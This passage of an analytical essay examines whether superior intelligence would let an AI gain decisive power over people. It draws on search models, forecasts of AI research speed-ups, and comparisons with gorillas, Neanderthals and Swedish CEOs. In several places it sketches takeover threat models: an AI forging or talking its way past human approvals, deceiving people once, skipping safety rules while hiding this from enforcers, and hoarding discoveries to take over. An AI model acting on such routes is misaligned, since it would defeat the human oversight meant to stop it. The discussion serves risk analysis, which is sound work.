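- Control is the set of actions an agent can carry out with its permissions, tools and physical access.

Luuk illustrates the difference with Archimedes, whom he considers as brilliant as Einstein. Archimedes could not have discovered relativity because he lacked what Luuk defines as knowledge: algebraic notation, a long record of planetary observations and experiments on the speed of light.

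Luuk scores intelligence (I), knowledge (K) and control (C) from 0 to 1 and defines an agent's competence as IKC + KC + C. This equals C × (1 + K + IK), so doubling control always doubles competence. Raising intelligence from zero to the maximum increases competence by at most half, even for an agent with perfect knowledge. Luuk calls the formula an accounting device rather than a measured law. It can't be evidence that control matters more than intelligence, because Luuk built that assumption into it.

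His model of search makes more testable claims. An agent faces a pool of hypotheses, and a fraction r of them would pay off if tested. With probability b the agent spots the best one and tests it. Otherwise it picks at random and succeeds with probability r. Its chance of success on each test is therefore b + (1 − b)r. Every test takes the same time, however clever the agent is, so the speed advantage of an agent with score b1 over one with score b2 is:

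M = (b1 + (1 − b1)r) / (b2 + (1 − b2)r)

Luuk calls an agent with b = 0.9 superintelligent and one with b = 0.1 regular. If one in ten hypotheses succeeds, the superintelligent agent's probability of success is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91 and the regular agent's is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so the superintelligent agent is about 4.8 times as fast.

| Share of hypotheses that pay off | Superintelligent agent's chance per test | Regular agent's chance per test | Advantage (M) |
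|---|---|---|---|
| One in 2 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 1.7 |
| One in 10 | 0.91 | 0.19 | 4.8 |
| One in 100 | 0.901 | 0.109 | 8.3 |
| One in 1,000 | 0.9001 | 0.1009 | 8.9 |

When most hypotheses are good, even a random pick usually works, so intelligence adds little. As good hypotheses become rarer, lucky guesses stop helping the regular agent, and M approaches 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 but never exceeds it.

### Luuk's simulations

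Luuk then simulated agents searching through 100 yes-or-no hypotheses. The value of confirming one depended on the state of several others, and some became testable only after the agent had confirmed others, as some technologies require earlier ones. In most scenarios he also added useless hypotheses. Each agent tested one hypothesis at a time until it had made every gain it could reach. The six scenarios varied how much the agent knew at the start, how many hypotheses were useless, how long a test took and whether there were chokepoints. Luuk ran agents at each of five intelligence levels 100 times per scenario, for a total of 3,000 runs. The table gives the average finishing time for three of the five levels.

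| Scenario | Regular (b = 0.1) | Superintelligent (b = 0.9) | Perfect (b = 1) | Superintelligent agent's advantage over regular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge in place, no padding | 22.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 1.8 |
| Most knowledge in place, many useless hypotheses | 97.8 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 7.5 |
| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Digital with chokepoints | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 |
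| Physical with chokepoints | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 |

Luuk argues that the case for a fast takeoff faces a dilemma, because it requires the AI both to get far ahead of everyone else and to finish quickly. In his model, the AI gets far ahead only when the search is full of dead ends, and checking for dead ends in the physical world takes time. Even the perfect agent needed 902 time units in the physical domain, compared with 9.4 in the digital one.

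That gap mostly follows from an assumption. The agents typically made 9 to 12 discoveries, and Luuk set each physical test to take 100 units of time and each digital test to take one. Whether the superintelligent agent's 979 units is slow depends on the unit, since that is about 41 days if a unit is an hour and about 16 hours if it is a minute.

Luuk's argument that a takeoff must be slow applies to an AI that has to invent new physical technology. He accepts that an AI that can do its damage through software alone is an exception, because it may be able to test ideas very quickly. He also sets aside the case in which people have already built something catastrophic and put it behind a single weak safeguard.

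The simulated chokepoints were ten hypotheses on which many others depended. In the digital domain, testing one of them took 20 times as long as usual, to represent a wait for approval. The chokepoints cut the superintelligent agent's advantage from 8.6 to 2.8, and Luuk concludes that they hold back superintelligent agents disproportionately. This is true of the ratio between the two agents' times, but the chokepoints delayed the regular agent by more units (56) than the superintelligent agent (41). Even with the chokepoints, the superintelligent agent finished in 51.5 units, well ahead of a regular agent that faced none. The extra 41 units matter for premise 3 only if they would give people enough time to notice the agent and stop it.

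The simulated officials also always gave approval eventually, and no agent forged an approval or talked its way past them. Refusals would have made the chokepoints stronger, while forgery or persuasion would have made them weaker. Luuk argues that an AI could not gain decisive control by deceiving one person if several people had to approve independently. That is a reasonable argument for requiring several independent approvals, but the simulation doesn't test it.

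### Where the limit of nine comes from

The limit exists because intelligence is scored from 0 to 1. An agent with the top score of 1 can be at most ten times as fast as one that scores 0.1. Luuk also tried weaker baselines of 0.009 and 0.0009, which raise the limit for his superintelligent agent to 100 and 1,000 times. The largest advantages in those simulations were 55 and 82 times. The limit therefore depends on where human researchers belong on the scale, which nobody has measured.

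The model also assumes that an agent's score stays the same however hard the problem is. A regular agent spots the best hypothesis one time in ten, whether it is choosing among ten or a trillion. But Luuk cites an estimate of about 10^33 potentially interesting drug-like molecules, and no chemist could pick the best of those one time in ten. If human scores fell faster than the AI's as problems got harder, the AI's advantage would keep growing. For example, if people could only guess at random (b2 = 0) and one hypothesis in a million paid off, an agent with b1 = 0.9 would be 900,000 times as fast as they are.

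All agents in the model also choose from the same list of hypotheses. A more intelligent agent might think of one that nobody else has listed, as happened when people first suspected that germs cause disease.

Luuk admits that fixing the time per test is his strongest assumption, since a clever agent might invent a faster test. He answers that the agent would first have to check the new test against the old one, which would take as long as the old test does. This check would delay the gain but not prevent it, and he concedes that later tests could become much faster and that his simulation leaves this out. He also assumes that each test gives a yes-or-no result for a single hypothesis, but one well-designed experiment can settle several questions at once.

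Running many tests at once would also speed up research, except when each test depends on the result of the one before. Luuk adds that parallel testing requires laboratories and permissions, which he counts as control. It would therefore favour whoever owns the laboratories, currently humans.

Luuk's distinction between intelligence and knowledge is also less clear when tests are fast. In *RevengeBench* (2026), five language models played repeated games against opponents whose strategies were computer programs. Information about the opponent helped all five. For GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, however, the benefit shrank towards zero over five rounds because they learned to win without it, while the weaker models still needed it. Luuk recommends keeping dangerous knowledge from AI systems, but these results suggest that secrecy protects less against a capable agent that can easily try again, and more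 where each attempt is slow or expensive.

### Limits on what thinking can achieve

Some limits would apply to any intelligence. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small measurement errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubled every day, measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply the error by about a thousand. Similarly, if each extra item in a computing problem doubles the time needed to find an exact solution, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items in the same time.

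These limits protect people less than they seem to. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, point out that limits on computation often describe the worst case and approximate solutions often work well in practice. A delivery company, for example, can use a short route even if a slightly shorter one exists. Some supposed limits are also only conjectures. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that certain problems cannot be solved much faster than by brute force.

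Their list of limits also includes the speed of light, the energy computing requires, the time it takes to move matter, imprecise measurements, and questions that logic cannot settle. They acknowledge that we can learn little from the list about particular abilities. For example, nobody can use it to work out whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a human brain.

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, asks how much "headroom" each task has, meaning room for improvement above the human level. Noughts and crosses has none, because a competent human already plays it perfectly. She estimates that forks have little, because they are already about 95% as good as they can be. She expects more headroom where people use clumsy methods, as they did for arithmetic before calculators, and where thinking time limits how fast the work gets done. She guesses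 that there is a lot of headroom overall, but considers the question open.

She also expects a lot of headroom in contests, where each side only has to do better than the other. This matters most for premise 3. An AI that could predict a war one day further ahead than the opposing generals might have a decisive advantage, even if it could not predict the war a year ahead. Grace notes that such advantages often cancel out, as when brilliant AI prosecutors face brilliant AI defence lawyers. That would reassure people only if they had AI of similar quality on their side.

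### Marginal returns to intelligence

An air force that is short of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots. Economists would say that the marginal return to pilots is zero. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, proposes applying the same idea to intelligence by asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. He lists five things that can limit even a very intelligent agent: the speed of the outside world, missing data, chaos and complexity, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. Particle physicists, for example, already have more theories than they can test, so being cleverer might not help them much until someone builds a bigger accelerator.

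Luuk treats such obstacles as fixed, whereas Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of them. It might replace slow experiments on live animals with faster ones on cells, or help build the accelerator. Amodei guesses that AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years.

Amodei gives several reasons for expecting a tenfold speed-up. Very few researchers make most of the major discoveries in biology, often several each, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Biologists also made some discoveries long after they became possible. They had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Many discoveries also don't depend on one another, so AIs could work on them at the same time. But he doubts that a century of progress could fit into a year, because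 some experiments have to follow others and laboratories take time to build.

Amodei's tenfold figure is close to Luuk's limit of nine only by coincidence, since Luuk's number comes from scores he assigned himself and Amodei's is a biologist's guess about one field. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter doubted that anyone could be confident there was no way to speed up or avoid most of these bottlenecks.

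Amodei's five obstacles include human rules, which he expects to slow down an AI that respects the law and avoids harming people. An AI that did neither could skip safety trials and ignore permits, though it would still have to hide this from the people who enforce the rules. Amodei expects diminishing returns to intelligence, but in a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he is still concerned about risks to civilisation from AI of the same level.

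### Speed, memory and copies

Luuk's model compares agents by how well they choose, but digital minds have other advantages. Genewein and colleagues list six that grow with computing power:

- They can take in and produce information faster.
- They can think faster.
- They can remember more.
- They can move to different hardware.
- They can copy themselves exactly, including everything they have learned.
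- They can share experience directly with each other.

Copying AI systems could matter a great deal in research. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at their usual rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years. If AI could do the work, a company could run 20 times as many copies within hours by reassigning computers from other jobs, or within weeks by installing new ones.

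They also estimate that the useful supply could grow about tenfold a year. Computing power per dollar rises about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware about 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms about threefold, which together give 11.25, rounded down to ten. If that continued for a decade, the supply would grow ten-billion-fold. Each copy of an AI that can run today could then become more copies than there are people on Earth, though larger models might use up much of the growth.

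Grace argues that the total amount of AI thinking matters more than how clever each system is. She thinks AIs with a combined capability slightly above that of the mathematician John von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but AIs with the combined capability of a million human civilisations probably could. It also matters how much of that thinking serves the AIs' own aims, since people will have assigned most of it to other work.

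Genewein and colleagues accept that AI researchers, however many copies there are, will have to wait for tests that run in real time and factories that take time to build. They also discuss an "abstraction barrier": AI trained on human writing may only be able to recombine human concepts. They think it very unlikely that a model trained only on science from before Newton could arrive at general relativity. Forming new concepts might require observing and experimenting on the world in real time. They suggest that large groups of AIs could still far exceed human abilities even if no individual system got past this barrier.

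Their definition of superintelligence requires an AI to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and to do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. This partly answers Weyl's point that AI should be compared with a society, since the definition already puts the AI ahead of a whole research field. But it doesn't give the AI that field's laboratories or funding, or an army.

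### Opponents who adapt

Unlike the laws of nature, people change their behaviour to frustrate an opponent. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) criticise AI design that treats the world as fixed. They imagine rival AI systems booking restaurant tables in San Francisco. The systems make phantom bookings to secure seats for their users, the restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking, and the false demand raises prices. Every system does its job well, yet fully booked restaurants have empty tables and hundreds of people can't get dinner.

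Trivedi and colleagues split the effect of a more aggressive strategy into what the agent would gain if nobody else changed their behaviour and what it loses when others do. Suppose a poker program notices that its opponent folds whenever the program bets high. Bluffing more would win it three extra chips a hand if the opponent kept folding. If the opponent starts to call the bluffs and this reduces the program's winnings by five chips a hand, it ends up two chips a hand worse off than before. Trivedi and colleagues call such a strategy self-undermining. They prove that this happens when the agent exploits patterns in other people's behaviour, those people respond in their own interest, their responses hurt the agent, and the harm outweighs the gain.

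Trivedi and colleagues doubt that a more intelligent agent could simply predict the responses, for three reasons. A powerful new AI creates unprecedented situations, so past data are a poor guide. People who know that a system is predicting their behaviour can change it in response. The many people, organisations and algorithms involved might also react to one another in too many ways to calculate. Trivedi and colleagues add that even if an AI could predict everyone, people in an open society might resist decisions they had no chance to contest.

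Genewein and colleagues reply that intelligence, as they use the term, covers performance on all computable tasks, including those that involve other agents who adapt, so a system that improved on this measure would in principle also get better at dealing with people. They agree that in practice developers will have to work to avoid building the kind of AI that Trivedi and colleagues describe. Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind belongs to both groups.

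For premise 3, the adaptation argument is strongest when a struggle is long and open. It is weaker against an agent that needs to deceive people only once, since they can't respond to a trick they haven't noticed. Trivedi and colleagues also point out that developers can change an AI system in days, while people and institutions can take months or years to adjust. Their main claim is about cooperation rather than victory. The booking systems harmed everyone without any of them winning, and a far more capable AI could likewise wreck a society even if it never gained control.

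### Which assumptions matter most

The table below shows how much the result of Luuk's formula can change when one assumption is varied at a time. Unless a row lists a different value, one hypothesis in a hundred succeeds, each test takes 100 time units, and the agents score 0.9 and 0.1. In the last row, the regular side's picks are treated as independent.

| Change | Superintelligent agent's speed advantage |
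|---|---|
| None | 8.3 times |
| It finds a way to test ten times faster | 83 times |
| The regular side scores 0.01 instead of 0.1 | 45 times |
| Every discovery also needs an approval that takes 1,000 units | 1.7 times |
| The regular side can run 20 tests at once | None |

The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) is just as sensitive to its assumptions. It assumes unlimited computing power, but AI can do only a share *a* of research tasks and people have to do the rest. If L is the amount of human labour, research capacity cannot exceed L / (1 − *a*)^(1/(1 − *s*)). Here *s*, which is below 1, measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for a shortage of work on another. If *s* is 0.5, an AI that can do half of the tasks raises capacity to at most 4 times what people could do alone. At 90% of tasks the limit is 100 times, and at 99% it is 10,000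 times. The limit disappears once AI can do every task, so most of the potential gain depends on the last few tasks that still need people.

Researchers using any of these models have to find out separately how quickly AI can make experiments cheaper, which tasks still need people, and how far human judgement falls behind on the hardest problems. They also need to know who owns the laboratories, since a side that makes much worse choices can keep pace if it has twenty laboratories to the AI's one.

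## What humans' dominance over other animals shows

Models alone cannot show how much advantage a large lead in intelligence gives, because nobody has measured the quantities the models depend on. Proponents often turn instead to the one very large lead that has been observed, that of humans over other animals. They argue that humans control the fate of gorillas because humans are more intelligent, so if AI becomes more intelligent than humans, it will control the fate of humans. Russell calls this worry the gorilla problem, and it is also the core of Ngo's "second species" argument.

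AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* bases the comparison on conflicts over land, in which people's wishes usually prevail over those of animals. People can harm gorillas without hating them, as when a farmer destroys their home by clearing a forest for crops. The conclusion is that what happens to the weaker party depends on what the stronger one wants, not that the weaker party will go extinct. Gorillas survive today partly because some people choose to protect them.

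Bostrom asked in 2015 why chimpanzees or Neanderthals had never "flicked the off switch to humanity", and answered that humans can anticipate threats and plan around them. Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, objects that the gorilla comparison evokes helplessness without showing which of a machine's abilities would make people helpless. The objection is fair, because humans differ from gorillas in many ways, including language, trade, tools and population size. The inference from gorillas to AI holds only if AI will have more of whatever gave humans their power.

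Greater intelligence does not always bring dominance among animals. AI Impacts points out that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but have not dominated them in any sense. Elephants and moths may have little to fight over, but people do conflict with the mosquitoes that carry malaria, and have not got rid of them after more than a century of effort. Someone who thinks intelligence brings dominance could argue more plausibly that it does so only above some threshold, which humans alone have crossed. In that case, we need to know what changed at the threshold.

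### Comparing children with apes

Humans may be better at every kind of thinking, or they may have a special talent for learning from each other. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) compared these explanations in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* by giving the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children. The apes lived in sanctuaries in Africa and Indonesia. The children were two and a half, old enough to talk but years away from school.

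The physical tasks included tracking a hidden reward as an experimenter moved the cups, choosing the larger of two amounts, and using a stick to reach something. In the social tasks, participants had to copy a solution, follow a pointing finger, or work out what someone was trying and failing to do.

| Percentage correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
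| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding others' minds | 65 | 40 | 36 |

The children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks, though the chimpanzees were far better at using the stick (74% against 23%). On the social tasks, the children scored about twice as high as either ape. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans evolved special skills for living in cultural groups, and that children use these to acquire most of their other skills. They acknowledged that the human speciality might instead be understanding hidden causes, including other people's intentions, because the children did better on the three causal tasks that did not involve handling a tool. That ability would be closer to intelligence as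 defined here.

Much of the gap between the children and the chimpanzees on the social tests comes from learning by demonstration, which had only three trials. Herrmann and colleagues later explained that apes often preferred to solve the problem in their own way, so the result partly reflects how willing they were to copy. Without those trials, the chimpanzees' social average rises to about 49%, compared with about 68% for the children.

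Other primatologists questioned whether the comparison was fair. In *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes*, a letter to *Science*, de Waal, Boesch and Horner (2008) argued that using a human experimenter put the apes at a disadvantage in the social tasks, since only the children were dealing with their own species. The children also had a parent beside them. Herrmann and colleagues replied that the children had been shyer than the apes, and that the only study to compare human and ape demonstrators had found no difference.

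Leavens, Bard and Hopkins extended the criticism to nine studies, including this one, in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* (2017). In all nine, the apes and children differed in where and how they were tested, how they were recruited and what relevant experience they already had. In one study, two apes raised among people understood pointing about as well as the children did. Upbringing may therefore explain part of the gap that Herrmann and colleagues attributed to evolution.

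The age difference between the children and the chimpanzees matters more for the gorilla argument. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, and a toddler who scores the same as a ten-year-old chimpanzee may grow into an adult who reasons far better than any ape. Herrmann and colleagues would credit much of that improvement to what the child learns from others, but the child's brain is also still maturing, and their experiment cannot separate the two effects.

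The tests may also be too crude to detect real differences in physical reasoning. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tests to 13 macaques and 5 baboons, which did about as well as the apes despite their smaller brains. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* found much the same for ravens. Either brain size is a poor guide to intelligence or the tests miss some of what larger brains do. If the tests do miss it, the tie between children and chimpanzees is weaker evidence than it seems that the two are equally good at physical reasoning.

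Apes can also learn skills from each other that they fail to invent. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) gave two groups in a Zambian sanctuary a box that dispensed food. A chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open while inserting the ball, and push it shut. None of the 66 chimpanzees managed this in three months. The researchers then trained one female in each group, and 14 others learned the skill, all after watching it at least nine times. Humans' advantage in social learning therefore seems to be one of degree.

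### Stranded explorers and cumulative culture

A modest advantage in learning from others can grow over many generations. *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human* (Henrich, 2023) describes cumulative culture as a process in which each generation learns from the last, selects and recombines what it has learned, and passes on a larger and more useful body of know-how. Eventually people depend on tools and habits that none of them could have worked out alone in a lifetime.

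The Harvard anthropologist Joseph Henrich illustrates this with explorers who lost access to that stock. In 1854 the American lieutenant Isaac Strain led a party of 27 across the Isthmus of Darien in Panama, against the advice of the Cuna people who lived there. The men were experienced frontiersmen, but they could not replace their fishhook when it broke or make the spears and canoes that the Cuna used every day. They ate poisonous plants and a toxic toad, and six men died before a British survey team with Cuna guides rescued the rest.

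Sir John Franklin's search for the Northwest Passage ended even worse. Ice trapped his two ships off King William Island in the Canadian Arctic in 1846. The 105 surviving men abandoned ship in 1848, and all of them died. Yet Inuit had lived around the island for at least 700 years, according to *The cultural evolution of technology*, by Boyd, Richerson and Henrich. They had caribou-skin clothing, snow houses, lamps that burned seal fat, and harpoons for catching seals at their breathing holes. Holmes (2016), in *The Secret of Our Success*, notes that their name for a nearby bay means "lots of fat". Boyd, Richerson and Henrich treat such disasters as a repeated natural experiment, in which people with the same mental abilities as the locals had ample time to learn how to survive and still failed.

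The deaths of Franklin's men have other possible explanations. *Franklin expedition lead exposure* reports that earlier studies had found raised levels of lead in their remains, so poisoning may have contributed. The men also arrived in a party of more than a hundred, whereas the Inuit there lived in small groups. But explorers had similar trouble elsewhere. A review of Henrich's book, *The Secret of Our Success* (2018), recounts how Burke and Wills died on their way back from crossing Australia, while their companion King survived because he made contact with local people.

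All these cases compare people of roughly equal intelligence but different knowledge. They show that ordinary human intelligence gives little power without inherited know-how. A far more intelligent agent might have worked out how to hunt seals in its first winter, so the cases do not show that it would also have starved.

Intelligence can even mislead someone who lacks the relevant knowledge. Henrich describes traditional cooks in the Americas who added wood ash to maize. The ash releases niacin, which prevents pellagra, a serious deficiency disease, but the cooks told researchers that it was only their custom. A clever cook who saw no purpose in the ash and left it out could have made their family ill.

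A capable newcomer with good teachers can learn much faster than the original inventors did. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two years among Inuit in the eastern Arctic. *The Changing Landscape of Arctic Traditional Food* (Lougheed, 2010) reports that when he reached the South Pole in 1911, he credited what they had taught him.

Culture also explains the timing of humans' rise better than individual intelligence does. People 20,000 years ago probably had much the same mental abilities as people today, but they could not have cleared a rainforest in a few decades. Boyd and colleagues cite an estimate that pots, weapon points and houses changed about fifty times as fast per generation as jaws, teeth and leg bones. Gorillas could not evolve defences against rifles and chainsaws as fast as people invented those tools. If AI systems improve much faster than human institutions, people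 could face a similar problem.

Intelligence still matters. Gorillas could not use a library, and humans needed some mental advantage to start accumulating knowledge. The claim about gorillas should therefore be that a difference in mental abilities made cumulative culture possible, and that culture gave humans most of their power. On this account, power need not rise steadily with intelligence, which weakens the inference that an agent more intelligent than humans would control them. But it also implies that a fairly small mental difference can eventually have enormous effects.

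### Why the Neanderthals disappeared

Neanderthals are in some ways a better comparison than gorillas, because they were much closer to us in ability. Holmes reports that, judging by brain size, they were probably slightly more intelligent than modern humans, though the monkey results are a reason to distrust that measure. Henrich suspects that modern humans outcompeted them because Neanderthals lived in small, scattered groups. He calls a population that shares and improves ideas a "collective brain", and argues that larger and better-connected populations develop better technology. Holmes gives the example of Tasmania, whose people gradually lost bone tools, fitted clothing and fishing after rising seas cut the island off from the Australian mainland.

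Neanderthals probably disappeared between 41,000 and 39,000 years ago. Researchers still disagree about why, and several causes could have acted together. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* sorts the proposed causes into population dynamics, environmental change, competition with modern humans, and interbreeding with them.

Genetic evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether Neanderthals were a dwindling, inbred species. In April, Kuta (2026) reported in *What Killed the Neanderthals?* that the population had shrunk as the climate cooled, and that most Neanderthals who lived between 60,000 and 40,000 years ago came from one lineage and had very similar DNA. But Day (2026) reports in *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger* that a June study of DNA from 27 late Neanderthals in Belgium and France found almost no mating between close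 relatives. One of the researchers, Benjamin Peter, said that this population "does not seem to be dying out".

The study itself, *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*, found no significant increase in harmful mutations between early and late Neanderthals. Its results match earlier findings that Neanderthals had a much smaller breeding population than modern humans. Prada (2026) reports in *Neanderthals May Not Have Inbred Themselves Into Extinction After All* that some groups were also in closer contact than researchers had believed. Henrich may be right about population size, but isolation does not seem to explain what happened to Neanderthals in this region.

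Climate is probably not the whole explanation either. *The Neanderthal niche space of Western Eurasia* estimates that the area with a suitable climate shrank before the extinction, but had been about as small around 153,000 and 270,000 years ago, and Neanderthals survived both times. The new factor was the arrival of modern humans. *What 15,520 simulations say about Neanderthal extinction* (2026) describes a computer model of Europe between 55,000 and 27,000 years ago in which climate rarely drove Neanderthals extinct unless the incoming human population grew large. Such a model can show that a large human population would have been enough to bring about the extinction, but not that it actually caused it.

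Modern humans may have displaced Neanderthals without fighting them. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* notes that researchers have not substantiated direct confrontations, and that the presence of a competitor might have kept Neanderthals out of the best territory. On the genetic-dilution account, repeated small migrations of modern humans gradually absorbed Neanderthals through interbreeding. Neither explanation requires modern humans to have been individually smarter or to have planned anything, so the case is poor evidence that the more intelligent species wins. It does suggest that a numerous newcomer can displace a capable species without a war, which should concern anyone who expects AI systems to multiply quickly.

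### A Stone Age genius and an average modern person

Grace compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average person in 21st-century America, to show what cumulative culture implies for AI. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from the intelligence of everyone who lived between them, and from markets, banks and communications that let him benefit from the work of millions of strangers. Grace concludes that an AI with merely human intelligence and no access to society would achieve almost nothing.

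She also thinks people confuse what a human can do with what a human society can do. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann working on it. Grace writes that expecting a mind somewhat better than a person's to produce a better weapon on its own is therefore "off by a factor of about a hundred thousand".

An AI twice as intelligent as any human would have access to the same technology as everyone else, not technology twice as good. If it had money, it could buy a larger share of that technology.

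This argument works well against a single AI slightly above the human level, but less well against a superintelligence made up of many systems, because Grace gives more weight to the total amount of AI thinking than to how clever each system is. She was writing in 2022, before AI began to settle famous open problems in mathematics. Mathematics may be a favourable case for AI, because a proof, unlike the Manhattan Project, requires no uranium, factories or construction workers.

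### Whether cumulative culture favours AI

If human power depends on a huge cultural inheritance rather than on brains, AI systems have already absorbed much of what makes humans powerful. The cultural explanation is therefore less reassuring than it might seem. Strain's men died because they lacked knowledge that the Cuna had never written down for them, whereas companies train AI on a large part of what humanity has written. Boyd and colleagues estimate that a manual of Inuit technology would run to hundreds of pages. A person might take years to master it, but a language model can take in that much text very quickly.

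AI systems can also copy themselves and share what they learn, so they could form a larger and better-connected collective brain than humans ever have. Grace guesses that AI systems will easily surpass people at using humanity's stock of information and at coordinating. If so, the corrected gorilla argument may reach nearly the same conclusion as the original.

However, numbers and connections may not be enough. In Henrich's account, technology improves through mistakes, lucky insights and chance combinations of ideas, which require people who think and act differently. Copies of one model may lack that variety, so a million of them might improve technology less than a million different people would.

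AI's discoveries may also strengthen humans. Grace argues that companies will usually sell the work of moderately superhuman AIs, so the results will join the knowledge that everyone shares. She sees no more reason for such an AI to build a private stock of knowledge than for a household to. But an AI that was trying to take over would have a reason to keep its best discoveries to itself.

People inherit some knowledge that isn't in any text, by copying habits and working beside experts. Grace points out that a factory's owner can use the knowledge built into it without being able to explain it. Nobody knows how much of this tacit knowledge an AI could reconstruct from books and videos, or how much it would have to learn by doing physical work. It could probably learn the rest as people do, but only if someone gave it access to factories and other workplaces.

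Access to institutions is a separate obstacle. Bob's power depends on whether he has a job, a bank account, legal rights and people who listen to him. An AI with the same knowledge might have none of these, and its wages would normally go to its owner. King and Amundsen both depended on help from willing local people. People could refuse to help an AI, though every job they give it provides some of this access.

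### Gorillas did not design humans

The comparison also leaves out that people are building AI, whereas gorillas had no part in creating humans. Developers choose what to train a system on, can test it before release and decide which tools and machines it may use. People can also study AI, agree on whether it is a threat and pass laws to restrict it, which gorillas could not do with early humans.

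But designing an AI does not guarantee control over it. As Goldstein noted, an AI's plans emerge from training, and its makers have little insight into them. The makers' advantage over the gorillas is greatest before they build a dangerous AI, or while it is still weak enough for them to change or switch off.

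## Whether the cleverest people hold the most power

Humans differ from gorillas in so many ways that it is hard to tell how much of human power comes from intelligence. Comparing people within one society makes this somewhat easier to judge, because they share a language, a body of knowledge and a set of laws. If intelligence brings power, the cleverest people should tend to end up in charge, but two prominent critics argue that they don't.

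While leading AI research at Meta, Yann LeCun called it a fallacy to equate intelligence with dominance. He pointed out that politicians and business leaders often employ people cleverer than themselves, most of whom have no wish to replace the boss. He expects engineers to build AI that is likewise cleverer than the people it works for and has no wish to replace them. He argues that the drive to dominate evolved in species that live in hierarchies, such as chimpanzees, baboons and wolves, and that orangutans, which are clever but not social, lack it.

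Much of this concerns what an AI would want, which is premise 2. Premise 3 depends on whether a clever subordinate who did want power could take it from a less clever boss, and some have. Stalin used his post as general secretary of the Communist Party, which was at first largely administrative, to put allies into key positions. But he rose through appointments and loyalty, which fits the critics' view of where power comes from.

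In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) recalls telling someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals across many domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world. Patel accepted that he had in effect defined intelligence as power, which would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, he argues, the most powerful people are not the most intelligent, and extreme power may be less closely related to intelligence than to height.

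Patel thinks power comes mainly from the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider his government legitimate. Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy give a false impression because they are designed to reward strategic reasoning. He accepts that an AI could seek power and that a digital mind could have a politician's skills. But companies mostly train AI for jobs like coding, and he doubts that skill at those jobs brings much power. He gives no figures for his comparison with height, but there are some for Swedish business leaders.

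### Swedish chief executives

Between 1970 and 1996, the Swedish military tested nearly every young man in the country at about age 18. In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer matched the results for 1.3 million men with records of who ran companies between 2004 and 2010. About 26,000 of the men had been chief executives. The tests measured reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding. A psychologist also interviewed each man and scored his "noncognitive ability", which included persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility.

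The median chief executive of a company with at least $1.3 billion in assets was in the top 17% of the population for cognitive ability, and fewer than one in five of these chief executives were in the top 5%. Adams and colleagues also combined cognitive ability, noncognitive ability and height into one score, weighting each by how well it predicted who became a chief executive. On that score, the median chief executive was in the top 5%. Noncognitive ability was the best predictor, followed by cognitive ability and then height. Patel's guess about height is therefore wrong for chief executives, though he was thinking of people with far more power.

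Intelligence helps more than the median suggests. Men who scored in the top 4% made up 17% of the heads of large companies, so they were about five times as likely as other men to run one. Most company heads still came from outside that group because it is so small.

Good scores were far from enough to make someone the head of a large company. More than a hundred times as many men in management jobs had a better combination of traits than the median head of a large company, yet never ran one in those seven years. This is partly because there are few large companies to run. But the three traits also accounted for only about a tenth of the extra pay that heads of large companies received. Adams and colleagues conclude that the skills that make a chief executive are hard to measure.

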